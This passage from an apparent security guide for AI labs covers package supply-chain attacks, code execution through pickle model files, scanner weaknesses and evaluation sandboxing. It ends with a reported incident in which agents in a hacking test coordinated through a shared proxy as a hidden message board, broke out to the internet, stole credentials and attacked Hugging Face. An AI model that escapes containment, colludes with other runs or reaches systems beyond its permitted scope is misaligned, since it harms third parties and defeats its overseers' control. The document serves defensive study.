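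Waiting a week to install a package also depends on other people installing it sooner. Willison calls waiting probably the best defence available, but says it relies on the hope that attacks will be "spotted by someone else". A developer spotted the March attack when his computer froze. If every developer had waited a week, he would have found it a week later, when everyone else was installing it too. Security companies reduce this risk by examining new packages before users report problems, but a week without reports doesn't mean that anyone has inspected the package.

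A more practical objection is that waiting delays security fixes. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, argue that attackers with AI agents can immediately learn from a public patch how to exploit the flaw it repairs, before users have upgraded. LiteLLM had several such flaws in 2026, including one in the code that checks users' keys and another that could let strangers reach its management functions in certain configurations (LiteLLM, 2026). Waiting a week to fix flaws like these would be a poor way to avoid a malicious release, because LiteLLM is a gateway that holds the keys for every provider.

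A lab can make an exception and install an urgent fix early if somebody has named the flaw, confirmed that the lab's own setup is vulnerable and compared the new version with the old. The second check is often enough to decide whether the fix can wait. Attackers needed a valid key to the gateway to exploit two of LiteLLM's serious flaws, and a critical one affected only a login feature that is off by default. A plotting library in a notebook accepts no outside connections, so it will rarely need a fix that can't wait until next week.

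Fixes are also sometimes released before the flaw is made public. The fixed version of the 0DIN scanner described earlier came out 25 days before public disclosure, so a lab that waited seven days to install it would still have had the fix in good time. Similarly, LiteLLM plans to give organisations fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before it publishes them. That helps those organisations, but it also means trusting another channel from the same company.

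A seven-day wait before installing new releases is a reasonable default for research tools and their dependencies, with a documented exception for urgent fixes. Applying the rule to indirect dependencies and build jobs, including those nobody has looked at for a year, matters more than the exact length of the wait.

### Internal mirrors

A lab can enforce both rules in one place if its machines install only from an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of approved packages. The mirror protects the lab only if new versions must meet some condition before they enter it. A package proxy that fetches whatever a machine requests would have fetched the malicious LiteLLM like any other version, and might have kept supplying it after PyPI removed the original.

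The lab's mirror also has to be the installer's only source. The PyTorch attack worked because the installer checked two sources and downloaded the package from the wrong one. If the installer can use only the lab's mirror, it won't download a package that a stranger uploads to PyPI under the same name.

Reviewers should compare each package with its public source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, recommends this because the two differed in March. They differed again in October. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that no public version of LiteLLM's source contained the package's malicious files.

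Harmless packages often fail the same comparison. Singh found five edited files in the October release, but four of the edits also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. A reviewer who sees such differences every month may stop reading them.

Review also takes time. The SAELens example in the previous section came to at least 32 packages on a rough count. If each package had one new version a month and a reviewer spent half an hour on each version, that would be 16 hours a month for one library. Most labs will not do this for everything. They could fully review the packages that run alongside model weights or produce scores used in release decisions, and rely on pinned versions and a waiting period for the rest.

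A lab doesn't need to review a package that it doesn't install. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the official Python package for Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and had never used the package.

### What provenance proves

Provenance is a signed record of how a package was built, including the pipeline and source code used. A lab can check this record to confirm that the package came from that pipeline and has not been changed since. The source code could still be harmful, or the person who started the build could have been unauthorized.

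Checking provenance would have worked well against the March attack if LiteLLM had been publishing signed build provenance. The attackers uploaded their versions directly, so those versions would have had no valid record from LiteLLM's pipeline, and a lab that required one would have rejected them. But LiteLLM announced its plan to add these records only after the attack. Many small research tools still don't produce them, so labs can't require them for those tools.

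In October the attacker used LiteLLM's own release pipeline, which "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). A lab that checked only for a valid signature would not have detected the attack.

A stricter check might have revealed that the attacker had pointed the pipeline at a different repository. The lab would have needed to specify in advance which repository to expect, and the record would have needed to name the exact source code. The record may not have included this, because a pipeline can truthfully record its own identity and still omit where it fetched the code.

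Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key, using a method that ties each signature to the identity of the build job. This is an improvement because there is no stored key for an attacker to steal and use later. It would not have prevented the October attack, in which the build job itself was compromised.

Provenance is still worth checking. It forces an attacker to take over a project's pipeline, which is harder than stealing one upload token, and after an incident it helps to identify everything else the pipeline made. But it shouldn't shorten the waiting period, because a valid signature is very weak evidence that a two-hour-old release is safe.

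### Credentials that expire and builds without secrets

The remaining controls limit what attackers can do with stolen access. They matter to a lab both when it installs packages and when it publishes them, since several labs and institutes release safety tools that others install.

Both LiteLLM attacks depended on credentials that remained valid after they were stolen or exposed. The Trivy token still worked three weeks after the attackers stole it. The LiteLLM master key still worked after 136 days; a 90-day expiry would have made it useless from 25 August. Expiry dates work even when somebody forgets to revoke a key, which is apparently common.

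PyPI's Trusted Publishing verifies the identity of a project's build pipeline and issues it a token that expires within minutes, so the project doesn't need to store a permanent one. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM compromised a package from Telnyx, a telephone software company, three days later. Telnyx then adopted Trusted Publishing, according to Akamai. The system would have made the March uploads much harder, but it doesn't protect against someone who can start the official pipeline, as the October attacker could.

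Build jobs should also hold as few secrets as possible. LiteLLM's scanner needed to read code but didn't need credentials that could publish a release. Dholakia and Jaffer write that after March, LiteLLM began moving the stages of its pipeline into separate environments with fewer secrets in each. OpenAI's signing job had the same weakness, because it downloaded outside code in the same place where it used a certificate.

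A lab can apply this to its own installs by splitting them into two jobs. The first has internet access and downloads packages into the mirror, but it has no credentials and can't read any weights, so a malicious package that runs there would find nothing worth stealing. The second has the weights it needs and installs only from the mirror. A malicious package that runs there has no easy way to send anything out, although it could still change an evaluation score.

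The table shows how each control would have fared against the two LiteLLM attacks.

| Control | March: direct upload | October: official pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Pin to an earlier digest | Blocks the install | Blocks the install |
| Seven-day wait | Blocks the install | Blocks the install |
| Mirror that compares package and source | Should catch it | Should catch it, among harmless differences |
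| Valid provenance required | Would block it, but LiteLLM had none yet | Passes, unless the check covers the exact source |
| Short-lived publishing credentials at LiteLLM | Would probably prevent the upload | Little effect |
| No secrets where the lab installs | Leaves little to steal | Leaves little to steal |

Pinning and waiting are the best measures, and a lab can adopt both on its own. Provenance and short-lived publishing credentials depend on whether each project adopts them.

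### After a bad install

If a malicious package has run, the order of work matters: isolate the machine, revoke its credentials, rebuild it, and then review what happened.

**Isolation.** The lab should disconnect every affected machine from the network before it replaces any keys. According to Singh, the October malware repeated its collection every hour, so a new key placed on an infected machine could be stolen within an hour. Staff should keep a copy of the disk and the logs for investigators. They also need to find all the affected machines, including containers built during the exposure period, which may still hold the package after PyPI has removed it. Datadog Security Labs advises against assuming that a machine is safe just because there is no proof that the malware ran.

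The lab should urgently revoke every credential the affected process could read, plus any it could have fetched from a central store of secrets. In October, the attacker was using stolen credentials about three hours after LiteLLM first learned of the attack. Datadog Security Labs would start with credentials that can be used to publish code, control build pipelines, read shared secrets or create new machines. An AI lab should give the same priority to any credential that can be used to read model weights.

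Revoking an old key is a separate step from issuing a new one, and confusing the two led to many of the incidents above. The simplest check is to try the old key and confirm that it fails.

Both attacks left files that uninstalling the package doesn't remove. According to the Korean account, users should delete the malicious files before installing a clean version, because installing over them can leave them in place. It is safer to discard the machine and build a new one from an image that predates the attack, with pinned dependencies. If the old machine held model weights, the lab should restore them from a master copy and check the digest.

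**Review.** Once the immediate danger is over, the lab should search its cloud and storage logs for any use of the stolen credentials, especially to read model weights or query unreleased models. It should also check any software or evaluation results the machine produced while infected, and may have to discard them.

The review should start from the earliest possible date of entry and not rely too heavily on early reports. LiteLLM's early updates in October contained assumptions that its investigation later overturned. The malicious release appeared on the 21st, but the attacker had had access since the 10th through a key that had been public in May.

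## Loading model files and research data safely

Pinning and waiting protect a lab from bad packages but not from bad model files, which researchers download separately and usually think of as data. Some common formats let a file run code on the computer that opens it, with the same permissions as any imported package.

### Why a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out one at a time when a program loads the file. Most do routine work, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some instructions can import a Python function by name, call it with arguments stored in the file, or change objects outside the model.

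Loading a pickle file can run code because Python can't restore every object just by copying values. An object that holds weights, for example, may need a function that reads them from disk. The pickle file records that function's name and arguments, and Python calls it during loading. Whoever makes the file chooses the function, and ordinary pickle loading doesn't distinguish between one that rebuilds a model and one that runs an operating system command.

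The call happens before the program receives the finished object, so inspecting the object afterwards cannot prevent the call. The malicious part can also be very small. Qin and colleagues traced 258 steps in one malicious model from Hugging Face, and only two were relevant to the attack.

None of this is new. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, date the public warnings about pickle to 2011.

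### Pickle files in interpretability research

PyTorch's save function uses pickle by default, even for a single grid of numbers, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026). The resulting files usually end in .pt or .pth. Most are ZIP archives that store the numbers separately from a small pickle file, which describes how to reassemble them.

Researchers save checkpoints, sparse autoencoders, probes, steering vectors and activations this way. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, sometimes with the state of the training program. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits activations into more readable components. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, for example to detect lying. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to activations to change the model's behaviour.

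All of these consist mostly of numbers and could be stored without code, but researchers often share them in whatever format their software produces. Probes made with scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, are often saved in pickle or in joblib, a format based on pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) also lists NumPy and HDF5, two common formats for large arrays, among those that can carry code. Only some NumPy files need pickle, and NumPy has a restricted mode that refuses to load them.

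A small file from another research group may deserve more suspicion than a well-known model. Fewer people have opened it, and a researcher will probably load it into a process that already has a model's weights in memory.

TransformerLens, SAELens and NNsight may read different file formats depending on the release and who uploaded the file, so a lab should check both the loading calls in the release it runs and the files on its own disks. PyTorch can scan a file without loading it and list the functions that its restricted mode would block, but the list may be incomplete.

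### How common pickle files are

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues used almost the same threshold but looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%).

These figures suggest that most people who publish new models now choose formats other than pickle, while the old files stay online. Pickle's share didn't necessarily fall from 45% to 9% in a year, because the first figure covers repositories of every age. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files. Interpretability researchers often study old models, such as GPT-2, so they may encounter pickle more often than the 9% figure suggests.

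A lab also can't avoid pickle by downloading only from well-known publishers. The most popular recent pickle file that Qin and colleagues found came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch can load pickle files in a restricted mode called "weights_only", which has been the default since version 2.6. This mode allows only a fixed list of functions and classes, which is enough to rebuild ordinary weights and some basic types of data. PyTorch will not load a file in this mode if it refers to any other function or class.

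PyTorch's restricted loading mode has had two serious flaws. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, one let an attacker run commands through a malicious file in version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. The original advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), rates this flaw critical. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, pointed out that people used the restricted mode because they knew the ordinary one was unsafe, so the flaw affected users who had taken the recommended precaution.

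Zhou also found the second flaw. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes how a malicious file loaded in restricted mode could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0, and the advisory appeared in January 2026, nine months after the first one.

Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as still vulnerable, so an administrator who installs every Debian update could still be running a flawed version. An automatic checker that relied on the OSV entry alone could also miss the flaw, because the entry lists the affected package as "pytorch", while developers install it from PyPI as "torch".

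PyTorch's restricted mode is well worth using because it blocks the simplest attack, in which a file names a dangerous function and Python calls it. But the documentation for the loading function, *torch.load*, still warns, "Never load data from an untrusted source." A file can still crash the program in this mode, and PyTorch's developers say that memory corruption may still be possible.

Some harmless files don't load in restricted mode. Kellas and colleagues compared the files in 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories with PyTorch's list of permitted functions. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that wasn't on the list. Together, these repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month.

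When that happens, developers are tempted to turn the restriction off for everyone. Flair, a library for analysing text, did so to load its own models. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* lists this as a vulnerability (CVE-2026-3071), along with a similar one in the machine learning library Keras (CVE-2025-49655). A researcher who loads a model through such a library might never know that it has turned off PyTorch's protection.

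A checkpoint can be unsafe even when its weights file is safe. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2288* (2026) describes a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library. With PyTorch versions before 2.6, the library could load a checkpoint's saved random-number state without the loading restriction. Someone who had carefully checked the weights could still have run malicious code from this smaller file. Transformers 5.0.0 fixes the flaw.

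A lab can set an environment variable, TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD, to impose the restricted mode on every call to PyTorch's loading function, including calls inside other people's libraries. This is a sensible default on any machine that holds valuable weights, although some programs will stop working and need to be dealt with individually. The variable has no effect on programs that load files directly with pickle or joblib.

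Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which analyses each library's source code to work out which functions its models legitimately need, and permits only those. In tests it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. It did better than PyTorch's restricted mode on the same models, but some researchers will still look for a way around a tool that rejects one harmless model in five.

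### What scanners miss

A scanner such as picklescan reads a pickle file without running it and reports dangerous functions. Hugging Face uses picklescan on the models people upload, so its mistakes affect many users who have never installed it.

*PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), by the software security company JFrog, describes three flaws that could let malicious files past picklescan. JFrog reported them in June 2025, and the maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 that September. In two cases, picklescan failed to read a file that PyTorch would still load. JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. The advice is sound, although JFrog has a commercial interest because it sells its own scanning service.

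More advisories followed in June 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) reports that malicious files could get past Picklescan versions before 1.0.1, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53875* (2026) describes another way past versions before 1.0.3. The stack.watch page *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan* counted seven published flaws in 2025 and 15 in 2026 up to 22 June.

The increase is less serious than it looks. Nine of those 15 flaws have catalogue numbers from 2025 but affected only versions before 0.0.33, so they were probably old problems catalogued late. Another tracker, *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities*, counts 58 flaws since 2025 and notes that none is on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. That is somewhat reassuring, but a lab might never find out that its scanner had passed a malicious file.

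Running two scanners helps less than one might expect, because both can have the same bug. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026) describes the same parsing error in picklescan and ModelScan, another popular scanner.

Qin and colleagues tested three scanners, picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling, mostly on harmless files from Hugging Face. They also included seven examples, taken from earlier research, that package pickle data in ways scanners might not recognise. None of the scanners could read any of the seven. ModelScan read only about 70% of all the files tested, and it flagged neither of the two examples of a new attack the researchers had found.

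False alarms were also common. picklescan flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it scanned, or 25.4%, and Fickling flagged nearly all of them. On Hugging Face, 2,998 of the 8,859 recent pickle files with a scan result carried a "caution" label. Another 21 carried an "unsafe" label, but Qin and colleagues inspected those by hand and found nothing malicious.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 files a lab downloads is malicious, and that its scanner always catches it. If the scanner also flags 25.4% of harmless files, it will raise about 254 false alarms for each real one. The chance that a flagged file is malicious is then

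1 / (1 + 254) ≈ 0.4%

Staff who see that many false alarms will probably start ignoring them.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, does much better on their tests. It traces what a file would do with each function, then uses a language model to check whether that looks like ordinary loading. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. In the example above, that would mean about seven false alarms for each malicious model caught.

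However, the researchers built the benchmark themselves, mostly from known kinds of attack, and included the new attack that DITTO was designed to detect. Their setup also sends extracts from the file to a language model on an outside company's servers. A lab might accept this for public downloads, but probably not for its own checkpoints.

Scanning a model file can itself run malicious code. HiddenLayer reported in December 2024 that this happened when Bosch's AI Shield Watchtower scanned certain Keras models. A lab should therefore scan unknown files on a machine that holds no weights or credentials. A failed scan or an unexplained alarm is a good reason to reject a file, but a clean result is weak evidence that the file is safe.

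### Safetensors

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. A file contains the numbers, a description of how they are arranged, and optional text metadata. It names no functions for the loader to call, so the loader doesn't need a list of permitted ones.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, commissioned the security company Trail of Bits to review Hugging Face's safetensors library in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reported ten findings after two person-weeks of work. Three were medium severity and none was high. Hugging Face had resolved nine by late April. It left the tenth, a minor issue with empty arrays, unresolved because the fix would have broken compatibility with other libraries.

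The most interesting finding was that the library accepted files with extra data at the end. Someone could use that data to make the same file valid in another format, so two programs might load different models from it. An evaluation team could then test one model while its colleagues deployed another. The library now rejects files with extra data at the end.

The reviewers also found that Hugging Face's tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run malicious code, because it had to load the original pickle file first. In response, Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt. That is reasonable, but conversion is still risky.

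Trail of Bits was fairly critical of how the safetensors library checks incoming data, and a one-week review by two people can't rule out other flaws. Still, safetensors has a much better record than pickle. The problems described below were in programs that use safetensors files, not in the format itself.

The safetensors format also doesn't ensure that the numbers in a file are correct. A malicious publisher could distribute a lie-detecting probe that fails on certain topics, and the file would load normally without running any code. Checking the file against a digest from a trusted source can show that nobody has replaced it since the publisher made it, but the lab still has to test whether the probe works.

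### Code that comes with the weights

A new kind of model may need Python code that isn't in any standard library yet. Publishers can put this code in the same Hugging Face repository as the weights, and the Transformers library will download and run it if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. A safe weight format doesn't protect the user from this code, because the library runs it separately from loading the weights.

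According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2609* (2026), LMDeploy, a program for running models as a service, turned this setting on automatically in versions up to 0.12.3, which allowed the repository's code to run without asking the operator. An attacker who could change which model LMDeploy loaded could therefore run code in LMDeploy's process, which might hold weights and cloud credentials. Version 0.13.0 fixes the flaw.

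In other programs, the danger came from a configuration file. MLflow, one of the experiment trackers in the inventory, stores each model with a file that names the Python module used to load it. HiddenLayer disclosed in September 2026 that MLflow's general loading function imported the named module without checking whether it was trustworthy (CVE-2026-79721). Anyone who could save a malicious model to a lab's tracker could run code on each machine that loaded the model with that function. Labs should restrict who can save models to MLflow as carefully as they restrict who can publish internal packages.

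Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found similar flaws in three research libraries: NeMo from NVIDIA, Uni2TS from Salesforce, and FlexTok from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three passed settings from a model's metadata to Hydra, a tool that creates Python objects from a description. The developers apparently expected the metadata to name only their own classes, but Hydra would call almost any function named there.

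Uni2TS and FlexTok used only safetensors for their weights. A researcher who refused every pickle file could still have run malicious code from a text setting in either library. The flaw had existed in NeMo since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format.

Palo Alto Networks reported the flaws to the developers in April 2025. The FlexTok and Salesforce teams released fixes that summer, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. NeMo now checks what each name refers to before calling it, which is a stronger check than comparing the name with a list of forbidden names. As of December 2025, Palo Alto Networks had found no malicious models using these flaws.

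Other libraries may have similar flaws. Palo Alto Networks counted over 100 Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of those libraries used Hydra in some way. Using Hydra doesn't make a library vulnerable, but a lab should find out how any such library handles a model's metadata before using it near valuable weights.

### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026, attackers put a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model page on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The copy looked almost identical to the original, but its instructions told users to run a script from the repository. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, login sessions and other credentials from Windows computers. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without showing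 an error.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* also reports that most of the likes came from automated accounts.

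The download count is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims. Real people may have made only a small share of the downloads, and a download did no harm unless somebody then ran the script on Windows. But the fake popularity may still have mattered a great deal if it persuaded real users to trust the page.

HiddenLayer found similar scripts in six other repositories, all under another account. Five had names that included GGUF, a format that, like safetensors, stores models as data. Neither a safe format nor PyTorch's restricted mode would have protected someone who ran the script. Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

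A researcher at a lab might do most of her work on Linux servers but browse Hugging Face on a Windows laptop that also stores her credentials for those servers. Before downloading a model, she should follow the link to its page from the developer's website rather than find it through a search or a trending list.

### Deciding what to do with an incoming file

A lab should first look for a safetensors version from the same publisher. Many repositories contain one alongside another format, and a researcher can download only the safetensors file. If the lab's existing software can load the file without code from the repository, she can record its digest and use it.

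Otherwise, the lab has to refuse the file, convert it on an isolated machine or load it in restricted mode.

It should refuse a file if nobody can establish who made it, or if a scan fails or raises an alarm that nobody can explain. It should also refuse any model that needs code from its repository until somebody has reviewed the code and made a fixed copy. The other two options deal with unsafe weight files, but not with separate code or with metadata that can choose which functions to call.

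Converting to safetensors is best for a pickle file that comes from a known outside source and contains only numbers the lab needs. Staff should do this on a machine with no network connection, credentials or valuable weights, because loading the file may run code. They should try PyTorch's restricted mode first. If it rejects the file, the error message will name the function that caused the problem, and staff can check whether the file has a legitimate reason to use it. They should then save the numbers as safetensors, copy only the new file out, and wipe the machine.

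Malicious code on that machine could also change the numbers during conversion. Before using the new file, the lab should check that its arrays have the expected names and sizes, and compare the model's results with those the publisher reported. These checks should catch crude changes but may miss a carefully hidden one.

Loading a file directly in restricted mode makes sense if the lab created the file and can verify its digest. Converting tens of terabytes of saved activations could take a long time and would add little protection if the lab already knows where they came from. Restricted mode is still useful in case somebody has replaced a file, but the lab should use PyTorch 2.10.0 or later because of the two flaws described above. Saving new activations as safetensors from the start is simpler.

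The table applies this procedure to some typical files.

| Incoming file | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors weights that the lab's software already supports | Load, with repository code turned off | The file contains no instructions to run |
| New model that needs Python code from its repository | Refuse until somebody has reviewed and copied the code | A safe weight format doesn't cover separate code |
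| Sparse autoencoder in a .pt file from a known research group | Convert on an isolated machine | The lab needs only the numbers |
| scikit-learn probe saved with joblib | Ask for the numbers in a plain format, or extract them on an isolated machine | PyTorch's restricted mode doesn't apply to joblib |
| The lab's own saved activations in .pt files, with matching digests | Load in restricted mode | The lab knows the source, and conversion would be slow |
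| Pickle file that the scanner can't read | Refuse | PyTorch may still load it and run its code |

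## Isolating the machines that run evaluations

Packages and model files bring outside code into a lab, but a machine that runs evaluations also executes code written by the model being tested. In a test of hacking ability, that code is meant to attack systems, and the lab usually turns off the safeguards that would stop the model from writing it for a customer. Only the isolation around the test then keeps the code away from real systems.

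In 2026, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests. OpenAI's models got past the isolation through flaws in the package proxy that supplied their software. Anthropic's models already had internet access because of a misconfiguration.

### The sandbox, the network boundary and the proxy

An isolated evaluation needs two boundaries. The sandbox limits what the code can do to the computer it runs on. The network boundary limits where traffic from the sandbox can go. It should be outside the sandbox, so that code which takes over the sandbox still can't change the network rules.

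A sandbox is usually a container or a virtual machine. Containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and code that compromises that kernel must still get through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host.

Many tests also need software that isn't in the sandbox when they start. A lab often lets the sandbox get packages through a proxy, because a direct connection to PyPI would require trusting the test with access to part of the internet.

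This makes the proxy part of the network boundary. It accepts requests from code that the lab doesn't trust, and it has the internet connection that this code lacks. A flaw in the proxy can therefore give the sandbox internet access, even if the lab has accurately recorded that the sandbox has no connection of its own. A proxy that many tests share can also connect those tests to each other, if one of them can leave a file there for another to read.

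The internal mirror recommended earlier avoids most of this, as long as it has no internet connection of its own.

### OpenAI's design

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, with tools such as a command line and a browser, and OpenAI controlled the network separately. Some tests had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a central cache. Packages came from Artifactory, JFrog's package proxy, which OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory could reach the internet for the limited purpose of downloading and installing packages.

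This was a sensible design by the standards of most companies. It reduced direct connections to the internet, made installs more reliable, and was meant to show which model did what on the network.

Many research workloads shared one credential, a weakness that anyone could have spotted without knowing of a flaw in Artifactory. From May, agents (models that act through software tools) used the credential to leave files for one another on the proxy, without needing to exploit anything. These files grew into a message board between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. A separate, read-only credential for each run would have made the board harder to create and the runs responsible easier to identify. It might not have been enough, since agents found another way to leave messages after OpenAI removed the shared credential in July.

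The test at the centre of the incident was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never planned to release. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up:

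(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that couldn't solve a task went looking for the answer elsewhere, and eventually for systems that might hold it.

### The alerts and what responders decided

An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the messages.

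On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

They had most of the relevant facts two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. A port sweep is normal in a hacking test, which may explain why this one didn't worry them, but it was happening inside OpenAI's research environment.

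The next alert came on 5 July, after heavy use by agents knocked Artifactory offline. This time responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised software add-ons and changed settings, which suggested that someone had administrator control. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July they had a rebuilt server running, without the shared credential and with the known weaknesses blocked. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day.

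It restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Six minutes into 8 July (UTC), agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but the proxy still accepted requests from the tests and was still connected to the internet, so another unknown flaw was enough to undo the repair. OpenAI should probably have expected this, since the models were good at finding such flaws.

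On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from the cloud storage where OpenAI keeps credentials and took over a research cluster, a group of machines managed together.

OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that a severe alert is false. If somebody had received a page at 12:03 and followed that rule, the runs would have stopped at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

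Hugging Face had already found and contained the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. The companies realised on 20 July that they might be investigating the same incident, when credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

This account of the alerts comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside review based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, and all three alerts fall outside those dates. The account is believable because it reflects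 badly on OpenAI, though nobody independent of the company has established why the on-call staff let the June run continue.

### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets. They gained full control of at least one machine and administrator-level access to a cluster. They also took production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

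The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports the outside reviewers' estimates that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Labs that download models from Hugging Face had reason to worry about tampering. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and says the company checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had changed a private source repository and proposed adding the change to the main code. Nobody merged or released it. The agents therefore reached Hugging Face's development process, but apparently not anything its users downloaded.

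At OpenAI, the agents gained administrator control of Artifactory and a research cluster that supported its virtual machines. They also replaced a test image stored on the proxy, which raises a separate question about whether scores can be trusted, and created connections that could have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

OpenAI's report doesn't list model weights among the things the agents reached, but they did get 956 secrets and control of a cluster, which would greatly help someone trying to steal the weights. These agents were looking for the answers to a test, and a lab can't count on the next attacker having such a narrow aim.

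### OpenAI's repairs

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected cluster. OpenAI then blocked all ExploitGym runs and cut Artifactory off from the research environment. It later removed Artifactory completely.

As one of the lasting repairs, OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. These protect the host better than containers do, but they wouldn't have closed the route through the proxy, because the sandbox had permission to contact it.

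For that, OpenAI is adding two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. The independence matters a great deal. Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of failing during a long evaluation. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or 1 in 400

If both layers make an exception for the same proxy, and the proxy has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of an escape is back to at least 5%.

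OpenAI still lets some high-risk workloads use a cached internet service for specific purposes. That service is in much the same position as the old proxy. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that tests can reach, but any services that remain reachable need as much scrutiny as the sandbox.

JFrog has also repaired its software. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Any lab that runs an older version should update it, and should do so urgently if the models it tests can reach the software. The rebuild of 6 July is a good reason to take further precautions as well.

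OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it, according to updates to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). Staff moved the weights of the whole model family into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations. By 23 July, they thought they had shut down every workload that used the family, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more checkpoint that was still receiving a little traffic. To withdraw a model quickly, a lab has to know where every copy is.

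Some of the other repairs were still in development when OpenAI published its report in August. They include a tool that can stop evaluations across the company by type of task, agent or workload, and a system that ends a run if the people it pages don't respond.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

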